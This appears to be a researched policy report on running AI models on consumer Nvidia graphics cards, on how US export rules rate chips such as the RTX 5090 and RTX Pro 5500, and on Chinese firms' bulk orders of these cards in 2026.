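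The LMSYS setup spreads the experts over many GPUs connected by NVLink, so each expert's weights serve a large number of users at once. Consumer cards cannot copy this well because PCIe is too slow for the exchange between experts. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, splitting even a small model's layers between two RTX 5090s raised speed by only 14 to 29% with long prompts. With shorter prompts and 64 requests, the pair was slower than one card. Running a separate copy of the model on each card works better.

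Knoop and Holtmann put the electricity cost of running small models at $0.0015 per million output tokens for short requests, $0.03 with 8,000-token prompts and $0.14 with 32,000-token prompts, at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware adds $0.01 to $0.05. Comparable online services charged around $0.20 per million tokens in January 2026. At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 RTX 5090 would pay for itself in 292 days against the cheapest OpenAI model they considered. At the November price, it would take about three years.

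Online prices will probably also fall over the three years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from more efficient models, which card owners can also use if the developers release the weights. Buying cards purely to save money is still a risk.

### Why controls on training miss inference

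Even when a model is too large for one card, inference sends little data between cards. Suppose sixteen RTX 5090s form a pipeline for a trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. Reading the active weights takes 11 milliseconds per token. If the model has DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, each card passes 14 kilobytes per token to the next, and all 15 handoffs take about 0.2 milliseconds with standard transfer. Inference also doesn't require the cards to exchange gradients, which in pretraining would be 2 terabytes per update for a model of this size. Over the internet, 15 handoffs with a delay of 50 milliseconds each would limit one user to little more than one token per second, so a pipeline works best in one room, though separate copies of a model can be anywhere.

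Rules based on training compute do not count any of this. They may not even cover the small models, since a dense model with 27 billion parameters could train on 62 trillion tokens before reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A distilled model can also inherit capabilities from a much larger model whose training compute does not count toward the distilled model's total.

Reasoning models shift more of the computation to inference by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They usually do better on hard problems when they write more. Qwen recommends allowing Qwen3.8-27B up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on agent tasks. At 81 tokens per second, an RTX 5090 would take just under an hour to generate that many. A user with a few cards can therefore get better answers to hard problems by letting the model reason for longer, without further training.

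Inference on consumer cards can also generate data for the next training run. Two RTX 5090s produced 141 tokens per second on each of eight simultaneous streams, according to *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency*. At that rate, the 96 cards that trained Puro-2B could generate about 4.7 billion tokens a day and would need 300 days to generate as many tokens as the model trained on. Developers usually want far less synthetic text than that, and they can run larger batches to generate it faster.

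The same cards can run many agents at once. If they all sustained Puro-2B's speed, 67,000 RTX 5090s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. Those cards could instead run about 268,000 streams of Qwen3.8-27B, without a fast network and without being at the same site. The number could be lower for agents with long histories, which need more cache. If the model usually fails at a task, running more copies helps only if the owner can reliably identify the occasional success.

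Open weights make it harder still to control access through large sites. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the home server with two RTX 5090s draws only about 500 watts. Asia Times reports that hobbyists in China use gaming cards to run open models such as DeepSeek's at home. Some open models already have dangerous uses. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, using only inference, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

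Controls on training still affect which models exist to be copied. If they delay a frontier model, they also delay the open models trained on its output. A developer can also decide not to publish weights. Chips for large-scale inference also remain scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. At four streams per card, serving Qwen3.8-27B to 10 million people at once would require 2.5 million RTX 5090s.

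## How export rules measure a chip, and where consumer cards fall

US export rules rate an AI chip mainly by its peak arithmetic speed. The RTX 5090 is too fast by that measure to be exported to China without special permission. But Chinese companies can still order the RTX Pro 5500, which has the same number of cores and more than twice the memory. The two cards are treated differently because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculates speed, how Nvidia markets each card, and a limit on memory bandwidth that is not in the main published rule.

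### Total processing performance

The rules express speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can complete per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts.

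The calculation uses dense speeds, which are half the sparse "AI TOPS" that Nvidia advertises. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needs a license for China. On its own, this limit would be easy to avoid. Nvidia could replace an H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, with four chips a quarter of the size and a TPP of about 3,960 each. The rules therefore also use performance density:

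performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimeters

The area includes only silicon made with modern transistors, roughly the 16-nanometer generation and later. The four small chips would have the same density as the H200, about 19, and would still need a license. To get below the main density limit of 5.92, Nvidia would have to enlarge each chip to 669 square millimeters without making it faster, and the set would then use more than three times as much silicon as one H200.

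| Card | Fastest dense speed (trillion operations/s) | Bits | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 588.3 | 8 | 4,707 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 1,032 | 4 | 4,128 | 5.5 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 2,015.2 | 4 | 8,061 | 10.7 |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 |

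Nvidia made the RTX 4090D and 5090D gaming cards and the H20 data-center GPU for China. The RTX Pro 5000 is a workstation card. For the RTX 4090, TPP counts the FP8 speed with a 16-bit accumulator, which is twice the rate the card reaches in ordinary training. Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards when they use a 32-bit accumulator, so this limit does not lower their TPP.

### Why BIS dropped the limit on links

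The first version of the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license only for chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 GB/s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link condition because chips just below it were almost as useful for training large models. It replaced the old list of criteria with two simpler paragraphs based on TPP and performance density. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, which supports the bureau's judgment about chips just below the link condition.

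Slow links limit training, but 400 GB/s is still fast enough for it. That is more than three times the 128 GB/s of an RTX 5090's PCIe connection, counting both directions. The old condition on link speed also meant that no gaming card needed a license, however fast its processor was. The RTX 4090 first came under the controls when BIS removed that condition.

### The consumer exception

The rules are stricter for chips "designed or marketed" for data centers than for other chips. The table shows when a chip needs a license for China, before any exception applies.

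| Product | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| For data centers | 4,800 or more | any |
| For data centers | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| For data centers | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Other | 4,800 or more | any |

The RTX 5090D's TPP is just below the 4,800 limit for gaming cards, so it passes. If Nvidia sold the same chip for servers, its density of 6.3 would put it in the most strictly controlled category.

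If a gaming or workstation card scores above 4,800, the seller can still try to use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller tells BIS about the planned export 25 days ahead, and BIS either lets it proceed or requires a license application. IAPS concluded that this gave Chinese buyers "partial, but not unfettered" legal access to consumer cards.

The exception seems to have been of little use for the top gaming cards. Nvidia designed slower versions of both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 for China, which it would have had little reason to do if it could rely on the exception. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* describes the RTX 5090 as officially banned from China.

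Whether a product counts as a data-center product depends partly on its maker's own choices. The GeForce driver license bans data-center use, which helps show that Nvidia does not market gaming cards for data centers. Workstation cards have no such ban, but Nvidia separates them from server cards by name. It sells the RTX Pro 4500 "Server Edition" for data centers and "Workstation Edition" cards for desks and rack-mounted workstations.

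### From the 4090D to the 24 GB 5090D

Since 2022 Nvidia has answered each new limit with a product that falls just inside it.

| Product | Limit | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 | 600 GB/s links | links, to 400 GB/s | peak AI speed |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | cores, by 11% | 24 GB of memory |
| H20 | TPP and density | arithmetic speed, by 85% | fast memory and NVLink |
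| RTX 5090D | TPP of 4,800 | AI speed, by 29% | all 21,760 cores and 32 GB |
| RTX 5090D V2 | probably memory bandwidth | memory and bandwidth, by 25% | all 21,760 cores |

The RTX 5090D is the first gaming card in this series that lost AI speed without losing cores. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, it kept most of the RTX 5090's specifications. Its AI speed fell from 3,352 to 2,375 AI TOPS, a loss of 29%, although the article's headline gives the loss as almost 23%. Gamers would barely notice, because games depend mainly on the ordinary cores.

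The card's TPP of 4,750 should have kept it legal, but in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, or other chips that matched its bandwidth, in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reports that officials cited the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers.

Soon afterwards, the restrictions also appeared to reach the RTX 5090D, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China*. *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* (Mujtaba, 2025) described the planned 5090 DD as a replacement for the banned 5090D, with the same core count and 24 GB of memory. Nvidia eventually sold it as the RTX 5090D V2.

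The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is too high to explain this change, so there must have been a limit below the RTX 5090D's 1,792 GB/s. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the April restrictions had set one at 1,400 GB/s. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter to a single company, without publishing a general rule.

The memory layout of the later cards fits that figure closely. Each memory channel on these cards is 32 bits wide, and on the RTX 5090 each bit line carries 28 gigabits per second. With 16 channels, its bandwidth is

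16 × 32 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 GB/s

Removing four channels cuts bandwidth by 25% to 1,344 GB/s, below the 1,400 GB/s limit. It also removes four of the card's sixteen 2 GB memory chips, which reduces capacity to 24 GB, so the smaller capacity was probably a side effect of the bandwidth limit.

The RTX Pro 5500 is stronger evidence. TechRadar reports that it has 28 memory chips of 3 GB each, split across both sides of the board. If two chips share each channel, it has 14 channels, which would carry 1,568 GB/s at the RTX 5090's memory speed. At 25 gigabits per second per pin, they would carry exactly 1,400 GB/s, which is the limit. Nvidia lists 1,398 GB/s, so the card's memory seems to run slightly below 25 gigabits per second only to stay under the limit.

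This calculation conflicts with a specification from PNY, which makes cards for Nvidia and lists a connection 416 bits wide, or 13 channels, instead of 448 bits. Lilly notes that Nvidia would then have to mix memory chips of different sizes, and that the figure may be an error. Even with 13 channels, the card would exceed 1,400 GB/s at the RTX 5090's memory speed.

### Why the RTX Pro 5500 may go to China

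News reports describe the RTX Pro 5500 as legal to sell in China, but they do not establish which provision permits the sale. *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (Tom's Hardware) calls the card "fully compliant" with US restrictions. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, also says the card meets the rules but gives no legal reason.

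The RTX Pro 5500 has 680 tensor cores, the same number as the RTX 5090, so at a similar clock speed and with no limit on tensor speed, its TPP would be about 6,700. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) lists the card's cores, memory, PCIe 5.0 connection and 600-watt power draw, but not the tensor speed needed to calculate its actual TPP.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia has limited the tensor cores to keep TPP below 4,800, as it did on the RTX 5090D. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, would then need no license for either its speed or its memory bandwidth. Its 84 GB of memory would make no difference, because neither TPP nor the bandwidth limit depends on capacity.

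Nvidia is probably not selling the card at full speed under the notification exception. The RTX 5090 has the same TPP and is also not a data-center product. If BIS accepted such cards, Nvidia could have sold the RTX 5090 in China when it launched in January 2025, before the bandwidth limit existed, and would not have needed to make the 5090D.

Individual licenses are even less likely. Under the current policy for licensed AI chips, Nvidia could send China no more than half as many cards as it had sold in the United States. Chinese orders already exceed Nvidia's planned production of the RTX Pro 5500.

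The simplest test would be the AI speed Nvidia advertises for the card. A TPP below 4,800 means fewer than 1,200 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which Nvidia would advertise as 2,400 AI TOPS. The RTX 5090D is just below that limit, at 2,375 AI TOPS. The RTX Pro 5000 is also below it, with 2,064 AI TOPS and 1,344 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Nvidia.

If Nvidia has limited the RTX Pro 5500 in this way, the card is less useful for training than its core count suggests. Its FP8 speed would be below 600 TFLOP/s, so the estimate of 838 TFLOP/s, which assumed no limit, would be about 40% too high. Each FP8 TFLOP/s would cost at least $19, about the same as on an RTX 5090 at the November price. Eight cards would take about 20 months instead of 14 to pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model. The inference estimates would change much less because they depend mainly on memory.

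The card's status also depends on its classification as a workstation product. It fits rack-mounted workstations, with blower or liquid cooling, and its owner can split it into two isolated 42 GB units. These features suit servers as well as workstations. If BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for data centers, the card would have to stay below a TPP of 2,400 to avoid a license. The workstation classification may therefore double the speed that Nvidia can offer in China.

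The RTX Pro 6000D probably had to meet the stricter limit of 2,400, because HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* describes it as a server-class product. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that Nvidia cut its cores and memory to meet the export limits. It has 84 GB of memory, the same as the RTX Pro 5500, and 156 groups of cores, compared with 170 on the newer card. Two procurement sources called it expensive for what it does, according to Tom's Hardware. A twofold difference in permitted speed might explain why demand for the RTX Pro 5500 is so much stronger, since the difference in cores is too small to explain it.

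### Case-by-case licenses since January 2026

For faster chips, the Trump administration has relaxed the rules. On December 8, 2025, the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Before then, BIS presumed that it would deny such licenses. It now decides case by case if a chip has

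- a TPP below 21,000, and
- memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Rubin, at 140,000, is far outside the limits. The RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 are well inside them, so an exporter could in principle apply to sell either to China under the same policy.

The exporter has to meet several conditions, however:

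- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau stays at or below half of what US customers have received of the same product since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer keeps the chips secure, screens its own customers and gives no access to military users or companies on US blacklists.
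- The exporter lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. The cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's share rather than the absolute number. The testing requirement also adds a cost. Most advanced chips are made in Asia, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that chips entering the United States for testing would presumably face a 25% import tariff. Shipping directly from Asia to China would avoid the tariff, but BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for exports from abroad.

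The policy is a compromise between two aims. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS statement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The caps and tests are supposed to keep China from gaining more computing power than the United States. China may not have wanted the chips at first. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

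The H200 still needed case-by-case approval in late 2026, according to Stan's report on the Chinese orders. BIS has since begun to require licenses, as of November 16, 2026, for AI chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The conditions apply only to chips that need a license. A company that buys H200s has to accept laboratory tests, customer screening and a cap, but a company that buys the RTX Pro 5500 apparently does not. The RTX Pro 5500 has a TPP just below 4,800, so it takes 3.3 of these cards to match the TPP of one H200.

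### What TPP leaves out

TPP does not include a chip's memory, the speed of its links, or the number of chips the buyer owns. These omissions can make it misleading, as with the H20.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 5500 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | probably below 4,800 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| BF16 training speed (TFLOP/s) | 209.5 | probably below 300 | 148 | 989.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 84 | 96 | 141 |
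| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,398 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Links, both directions (GB/s) | 128 | 128 | 900 | 900 |

The RTX 5090's TPP is almost three times the H20's. But when a chip serves a single user, its speed depends on memory bandwidth, and the H20 can produce 2.2 times as many tokens per second. The H20 also has three times the memory and seven times the link speed, which matter for large models. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* explains that Nvidia capped the H20's computing power to meet the US limits.

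Senators objected to this gap in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee. They wrote that the Biden administration had barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024 but had not restricted chips that contain it, such as the H20. The April 2025 license requirement closed the gap for a few months. In July, the Trump administration said it would approve H20 licenses.

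TPP is also a poor guide to training speed for comparing gaming cards with other products. The H200's TPP is 2.4 times the RTX 5090's, but its peak training speed with 32-bit accumulation is 4.7 times as high. An RTX Pro 5500 with a TPP just below 4,800, which is lower than the RTX 5090's, could train up to 43% faster than that card if Nvidia has not halved its rate for 32-bit accumulation. A TPP limit could therefore block one card while allowing another that trains faster.

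The largest omission is quantity, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to address it. Exporters must report the combined TPP of all the chips in a license application, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. BIS's January 2025 rule on large clusters, part of the AI Diffusion Framework that the administration later abandoned, would have given many countries a total allocation in TPP. Neither measure covers cards that need no license.

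An older rule does cover them in one situation. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license for chips that they know will go into a "supercomputer" in China, even if the chips would not otherwise need one. The definition is a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a small warehouse. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.) The RTX 5090's ordinary cores reach 104.8 TFLOP/s at 32 bits, so the number of cards that meets the definition is

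200×10¹⁵ / 104.8×10¹² ≈ 1,900

That is about 240 eight-card servers. An RTX Pro 5500 has the same number of cores, so its figure should be similar.

This rule could in principle stop many large purchases, but it depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that Chinese buyers were likely to put H20s into supercomputers in violation of the rule. It said that Tencent had very likely already done so, and that DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was also likely in breach. If the paper is right, the rule did not prevent clusters of H20s, which are far more conspicuous than workstation cards.

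### Proposals for better criteria

BIS could add criteria for the properties that TPP leaves out. It already did this for memory bandwidth in April 2025 and January 2026, and Kryś and colleagues also recommend a bandwidth criterion. A bandwidth limit works well against chips such as the H20, but it is less effective against graphics cards because their bandwidth is already modest and buyers can use more cards. The RTX Pro 5500 has only 22% less bandwidth than the RTX 5090, and it has 52 GB more memory.

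A limit on memory capacity would separate current gaming cards from the RTX Pro 5500. Games run well on 32 GB, so a threshold of 48 GB would affect few players. But it would affect engineers and film studios, and Chinese workshops already add memory to gaming cards. The January 2026 policy requires applicants to report a chip's link speed and the memory in its package, but BIS set no limit on either for case-by-case review. The reported capacity would exclude the 84 GB on an RTX Pro 5500, because graphics memory sits on the board beside the chip's package.

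Reviving the old limit on link speed would not help, since the RTX Pro 5500's PCIe connection is far below 600 GB/s. Calculating TPP from the speed a chip reaches with 32-bit accumulation would be more promising. This would lower the rating of gaming cards but not workstation cards, which better reflects each card's value for training. However, Nvidia halves gaming cards' speed at 32-bit accumulation by adding a restriction to the chip, and someone might find a way to remove it. Developers may also learn to train well in FP4, where gaming cards have no such restriction.

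IAPS, which wanted to keep the data-center distinction until someone finds a technical definition that makers cannot design around, advised BIS to use the license exception more selectively in the meantime. BIS would

- refuse the exception to blacklisted companies and others closely tied to them,
- refuse it for any future consumer card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads,
- require chip makers to check their customers as a condition of using it.

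IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards a Chinese stockpiler acquires to about a third. It also suggested that chip makers design consumer cards to differ more clearly from data-center GPUs, which would make a technical definition easier to write.

Nvidia's products since 2022 support IAPS's doubts about technical limits. The RTX 4090D and 5090D came within 2% of the TPP limit, and the RTX Pro 5500 is within 0.2% of the reported bandwidth limit. The limits did leave Chinese buyers with slower cards, but a buyer can make up for a 29% loss of AI speed with 1.4 times as many cards, if enough are available and the workload divides well among them.

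The same objection applies to the data-center distinction, because a maker can market a powerful card for workstations and the buyer can put it in a server. IAPS's plan for the exception would not restrict such a card either. If the RTX Pro 5500's TPP is below 4,800, Nvidia does not need the exception, so BIS could not block the card by refusing it.

BIS can also restrict a product by name, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. A maker cannot avoid that by trimming a specification, at least until it launches another product. But companies cannot plan for such a restriction. Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet the published limits, and it expected to lose $5.5 billion from the restriction.

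## Bulk purchases of permitted cards for AI in China

Chinese companies have begun to make up for weaker cards by buying more of them. *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, published by Tom's Hardware in October 2026, summarized a Financial Times report that Chinese companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI. By early December they had also ordered more than 10 million RTX Pro 5500s, but Nvidia was expected to deliver only tens of thousands by early 2027.

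### From refusal to rush

A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Stan, they hoped that Washington would allow sales of more powerful chips. In the Korean news article *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, 권 (2026) reports that buyers had considered the card overpriced, that Nvidia has since discontinued it, and that its price in China has doubled.

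The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that companies without access to data-center GPUs were using racks of the RTX 5090D V2, a card Nvidia had made for Chinese gamers, for training and inference. On May 15, 2026, China stopped granting import permits for the card. Chinese customs published no formal notice and gave no reason.

The import ban was part of a wider policy. Beijing had been telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, arguing that chips from Huawei and Cambricon now matched them. President Trump said the same month that China was blocking H200 purchases that the United States had approved. In the spring of 2026, Chinese policy restricted sales of these products more than American policy did.

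But China does not make enough chips to replace the imports. Its production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but fell short of what its biggest technology companies wanted, according to Tom's Hardware. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company was limiting foreign sales because it could hardly meet demand at home, 정 reports.

### Orders and deliveries

Nvidia added the RTX Pro 5500 to its website in September 2026, apparently without a press release, as Lilly noted at the time. On October 13 Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, told investors that it would buy 20,000 of the cards. A week later Reuters reported much larger orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

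The table separates what customers have ordered from what Nvidia can make and what it expects to deliver.

| | RTX Pro 5500s | Date reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over 3 million | October 20 |
| Orders from all Chinese customers | over 6 million | October 20 |
| Orders from all Chinese customers | over 10 million | December 2 |
| Maximum world production in 2027 | 3 million | October 20 |
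| Planned production over one to two years | 6 million | December 2 |
| Expected deliveries to China by early 2027 | about 60,000 | November 4 |

*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report republished by BNN Bloomberg, attributes the October figures to anonymous sources. Nvidia had told customers and partners that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders. Samples were due in December and commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin.

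정 cites The Information, a technology news site, for the December figures. The two production figures are consistent if Nvidia makes 3 million cards a year for two years. Even if all of those cards went to China, they would fill only 60% of the orders.

Estimates of deliveries differ more. One of the Reuters sources said partners might receive 5 to 10% of what they had requested, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 of the first 6 million cards. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources expected "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) explains that the lower figure covers only about four months. Both estimates could therefore be right. But if China receives at most 600,000 cards in a year when Nvidia could make 3 million, Nvidia must either sell most of its cards elsewhere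 or make far fewer.

The order totals probably exceed the number of cards companies intend to use. At $11,400 each, 10 million cards would cost $114 billion, not counting servers, networks and buildings. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. Several resellers may also have placed orders to serve the same customer. The total is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't reliably predict how much computing power China will gain.

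Beijing appears willing to let this card in, although it could still refuse permits as it did for the RTX 5090D V2. Large companies that had been told to avoid Nvidia's products would be unlikely to order millions of cards openly if they expected customs to stop them. According to news reports, Tansun and Weimob, two of the buyers, did not list a Chinese import ban among the risks in their announcements. Tansun warned of shortages and foreign technology restrictions.

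According to 정, however, Reuters reported in early December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would shift part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese chips. This could reduce orders for the RTX Pro 5500 if Chinese chipmakers can deliver.

### Training on linked cards

The first reports said that buyers wanted the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. But on December 2, Liu reported in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had found they could train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. Liu cites three people with direct knowledge. 정's summary says these were early tests with the RTX Pro 5500 and that linked cards could pretrain small models.

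It is unclear how many RTX Pro 5500s the companies could have used. Nvidia had promised only samples for December. The tests may have used a small early batch, or run partly on a similar card such as the RTX Pro 6000D. The reports also do not give the models' sizes or how much of the cards' speed the companies achieved.

The result is unsurprising, because Puro-2B's developers had already pretrained a 2-billion-parameter model on 96 gaming cards with less memory. More importantly, companies with large engineering teams and budgets are now working on the problem. With 5,000 RTX Pro 5500s, they could pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 37 to 75 days, if each card reached 20 to 40% of its probable BF16 peak of 297 TFLOP/s. This estimate assumes that Nvidia has limited the card's speed to satisfy the export rules but has not also halved it for 32-bit accumulation. With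 both limits, the run would take twice as long.

Weimob, a Chinese company that sells marketing and online-shopping software, plans a cluster of about that size. The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026) reports that Weimob will buy roughly 5,000 cards, mainly to generate images and short marketing videos for merchants. A subsidiary will rent spare capacity to other companies. The cards would cost $57 million at the price the large buyers are paying, and would draw 3 megawatts. Weimob says the results depend on supply, delivery dates, deployment progress and demand.

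A cluster of this size may fall under the older US rule on supercomputers, which can require a license even for chips that otherwise need none. If the RTX Pro 5500's ordinary cores are as fast as the RTX 5090's, 5,000 cards reach about 520 petaflops at 32 bits, or 2.6 times the limit. The rule would apply if Weimob put them all in one room of ordinary data-center size and the exporter knew about it. The exporter could hardly deny knowing about a cluster that Weimob had announced. Tansun's 20,000 cards could also fall under the rule, depending on how the company or its customers install them.

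Weimob is still planning its cluster, and Tansun has only agreed to buy. Commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 start in 2027, so there were probably no large working clusters of them at the beginning of December 2026. But many of the million gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies had already bought are probably in use.

### What the cards add up to

An estimate in H100-equivalents makes the numbers comparable with other fleets:

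H100-equivalents = number of cards × card's speed / H100's speed

Nvidia's published specifications for the RTX Pro 5500 leave its AI speed unclear. If the card has the same TPP as the RTX 5090D, which Tom's Hardware gives as 4,750, its peak speed is 30% of an H100's (4,750 / 15,832).

In a very large training run, the cards would lose more time to communication than H100s would. If they achieve 20% of their peak and H100s achieve 35%, each card is equivalent to 0.30 × 20/35 = 0.17 of an H100. Decoding depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and each card has 1,398 / 3,350 = 0.42 times the bandwidth of an H100.

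| RTX Pro 5500s | By peak speed | In a very large training run | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (expected by early 2027) | 18,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 million | 300,000 | 170,000 | 420,000 |
| 6 million (planned production) | 1.8 million | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |

If Nvidia has not limited the card's AI speed, the first two columns of results would be about 40% higher. If it has limited that speed and also halved the speed for 32-bit accumulation, the training column would be half as high.

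The first 60,000 cards are a modest addition, equal in peak speed to 6% of one of the largest data centers of December 2025, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If one company had all 60,000 cards and ran them at 20% of their peak speed for Puro-2B's mix of FP8 and BF16, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about seven months. But Nvidia will divide the cards among many buyers, and Tansun's order alone would take a third.

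One million cards would match one of those largest data centers in peak speed but would draw 600 megawatts, nearly three times as much as H100s with the same total speed. The million gaming and workstation cards already bought are probably slower in total. An RTX 5090 has only 21% of an H100's BF16 speed with 32-bit accumulation, and the versions Nvidia made for China are no faster.

Six million cards would provide slightly more computing power than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But at 3 million cards a year, Nvidia would need until late 2028 to make them, and OpenAI's fleet has been quadrupling each year. If OpenAI kept growing at that rate through 2027, it would have about 28 million H100-equivalents, and the 6 million cards, which China's companies would have to share, would equal 6% of its computing power.

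The cards are also expensive for their speed. At $11,400 each, they cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent of peak speed, while an H100 sells for $25,000 or more where it is available. Buyers in China are paying more for the same speed, which suggests that the controls on data-center GPUs have created a shortage there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the restrictions cut the company's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from near monopoly to effectively nothing, BNN Bloomberg reports.

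### The stockpiling forecasts

IAPS tried to predict how many consumer cards China could accumulate. Its undated study was probably written in 2024, since it refers to GPT-5 as a future model and recommends that Congress approve the budget BIS requested for fiscal year 2025. The researchers simulated purchases through 2035. They used published research and interviews with specialists in distributed computing to estimate the loss of performance in AI work.

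The simulations covered three scenarios:

- In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if US controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on consumer cards did not change much.
- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and used it as an upper bound.
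- With improved enforcement, they have less access to legal cards and have to smuggle some of their supply.

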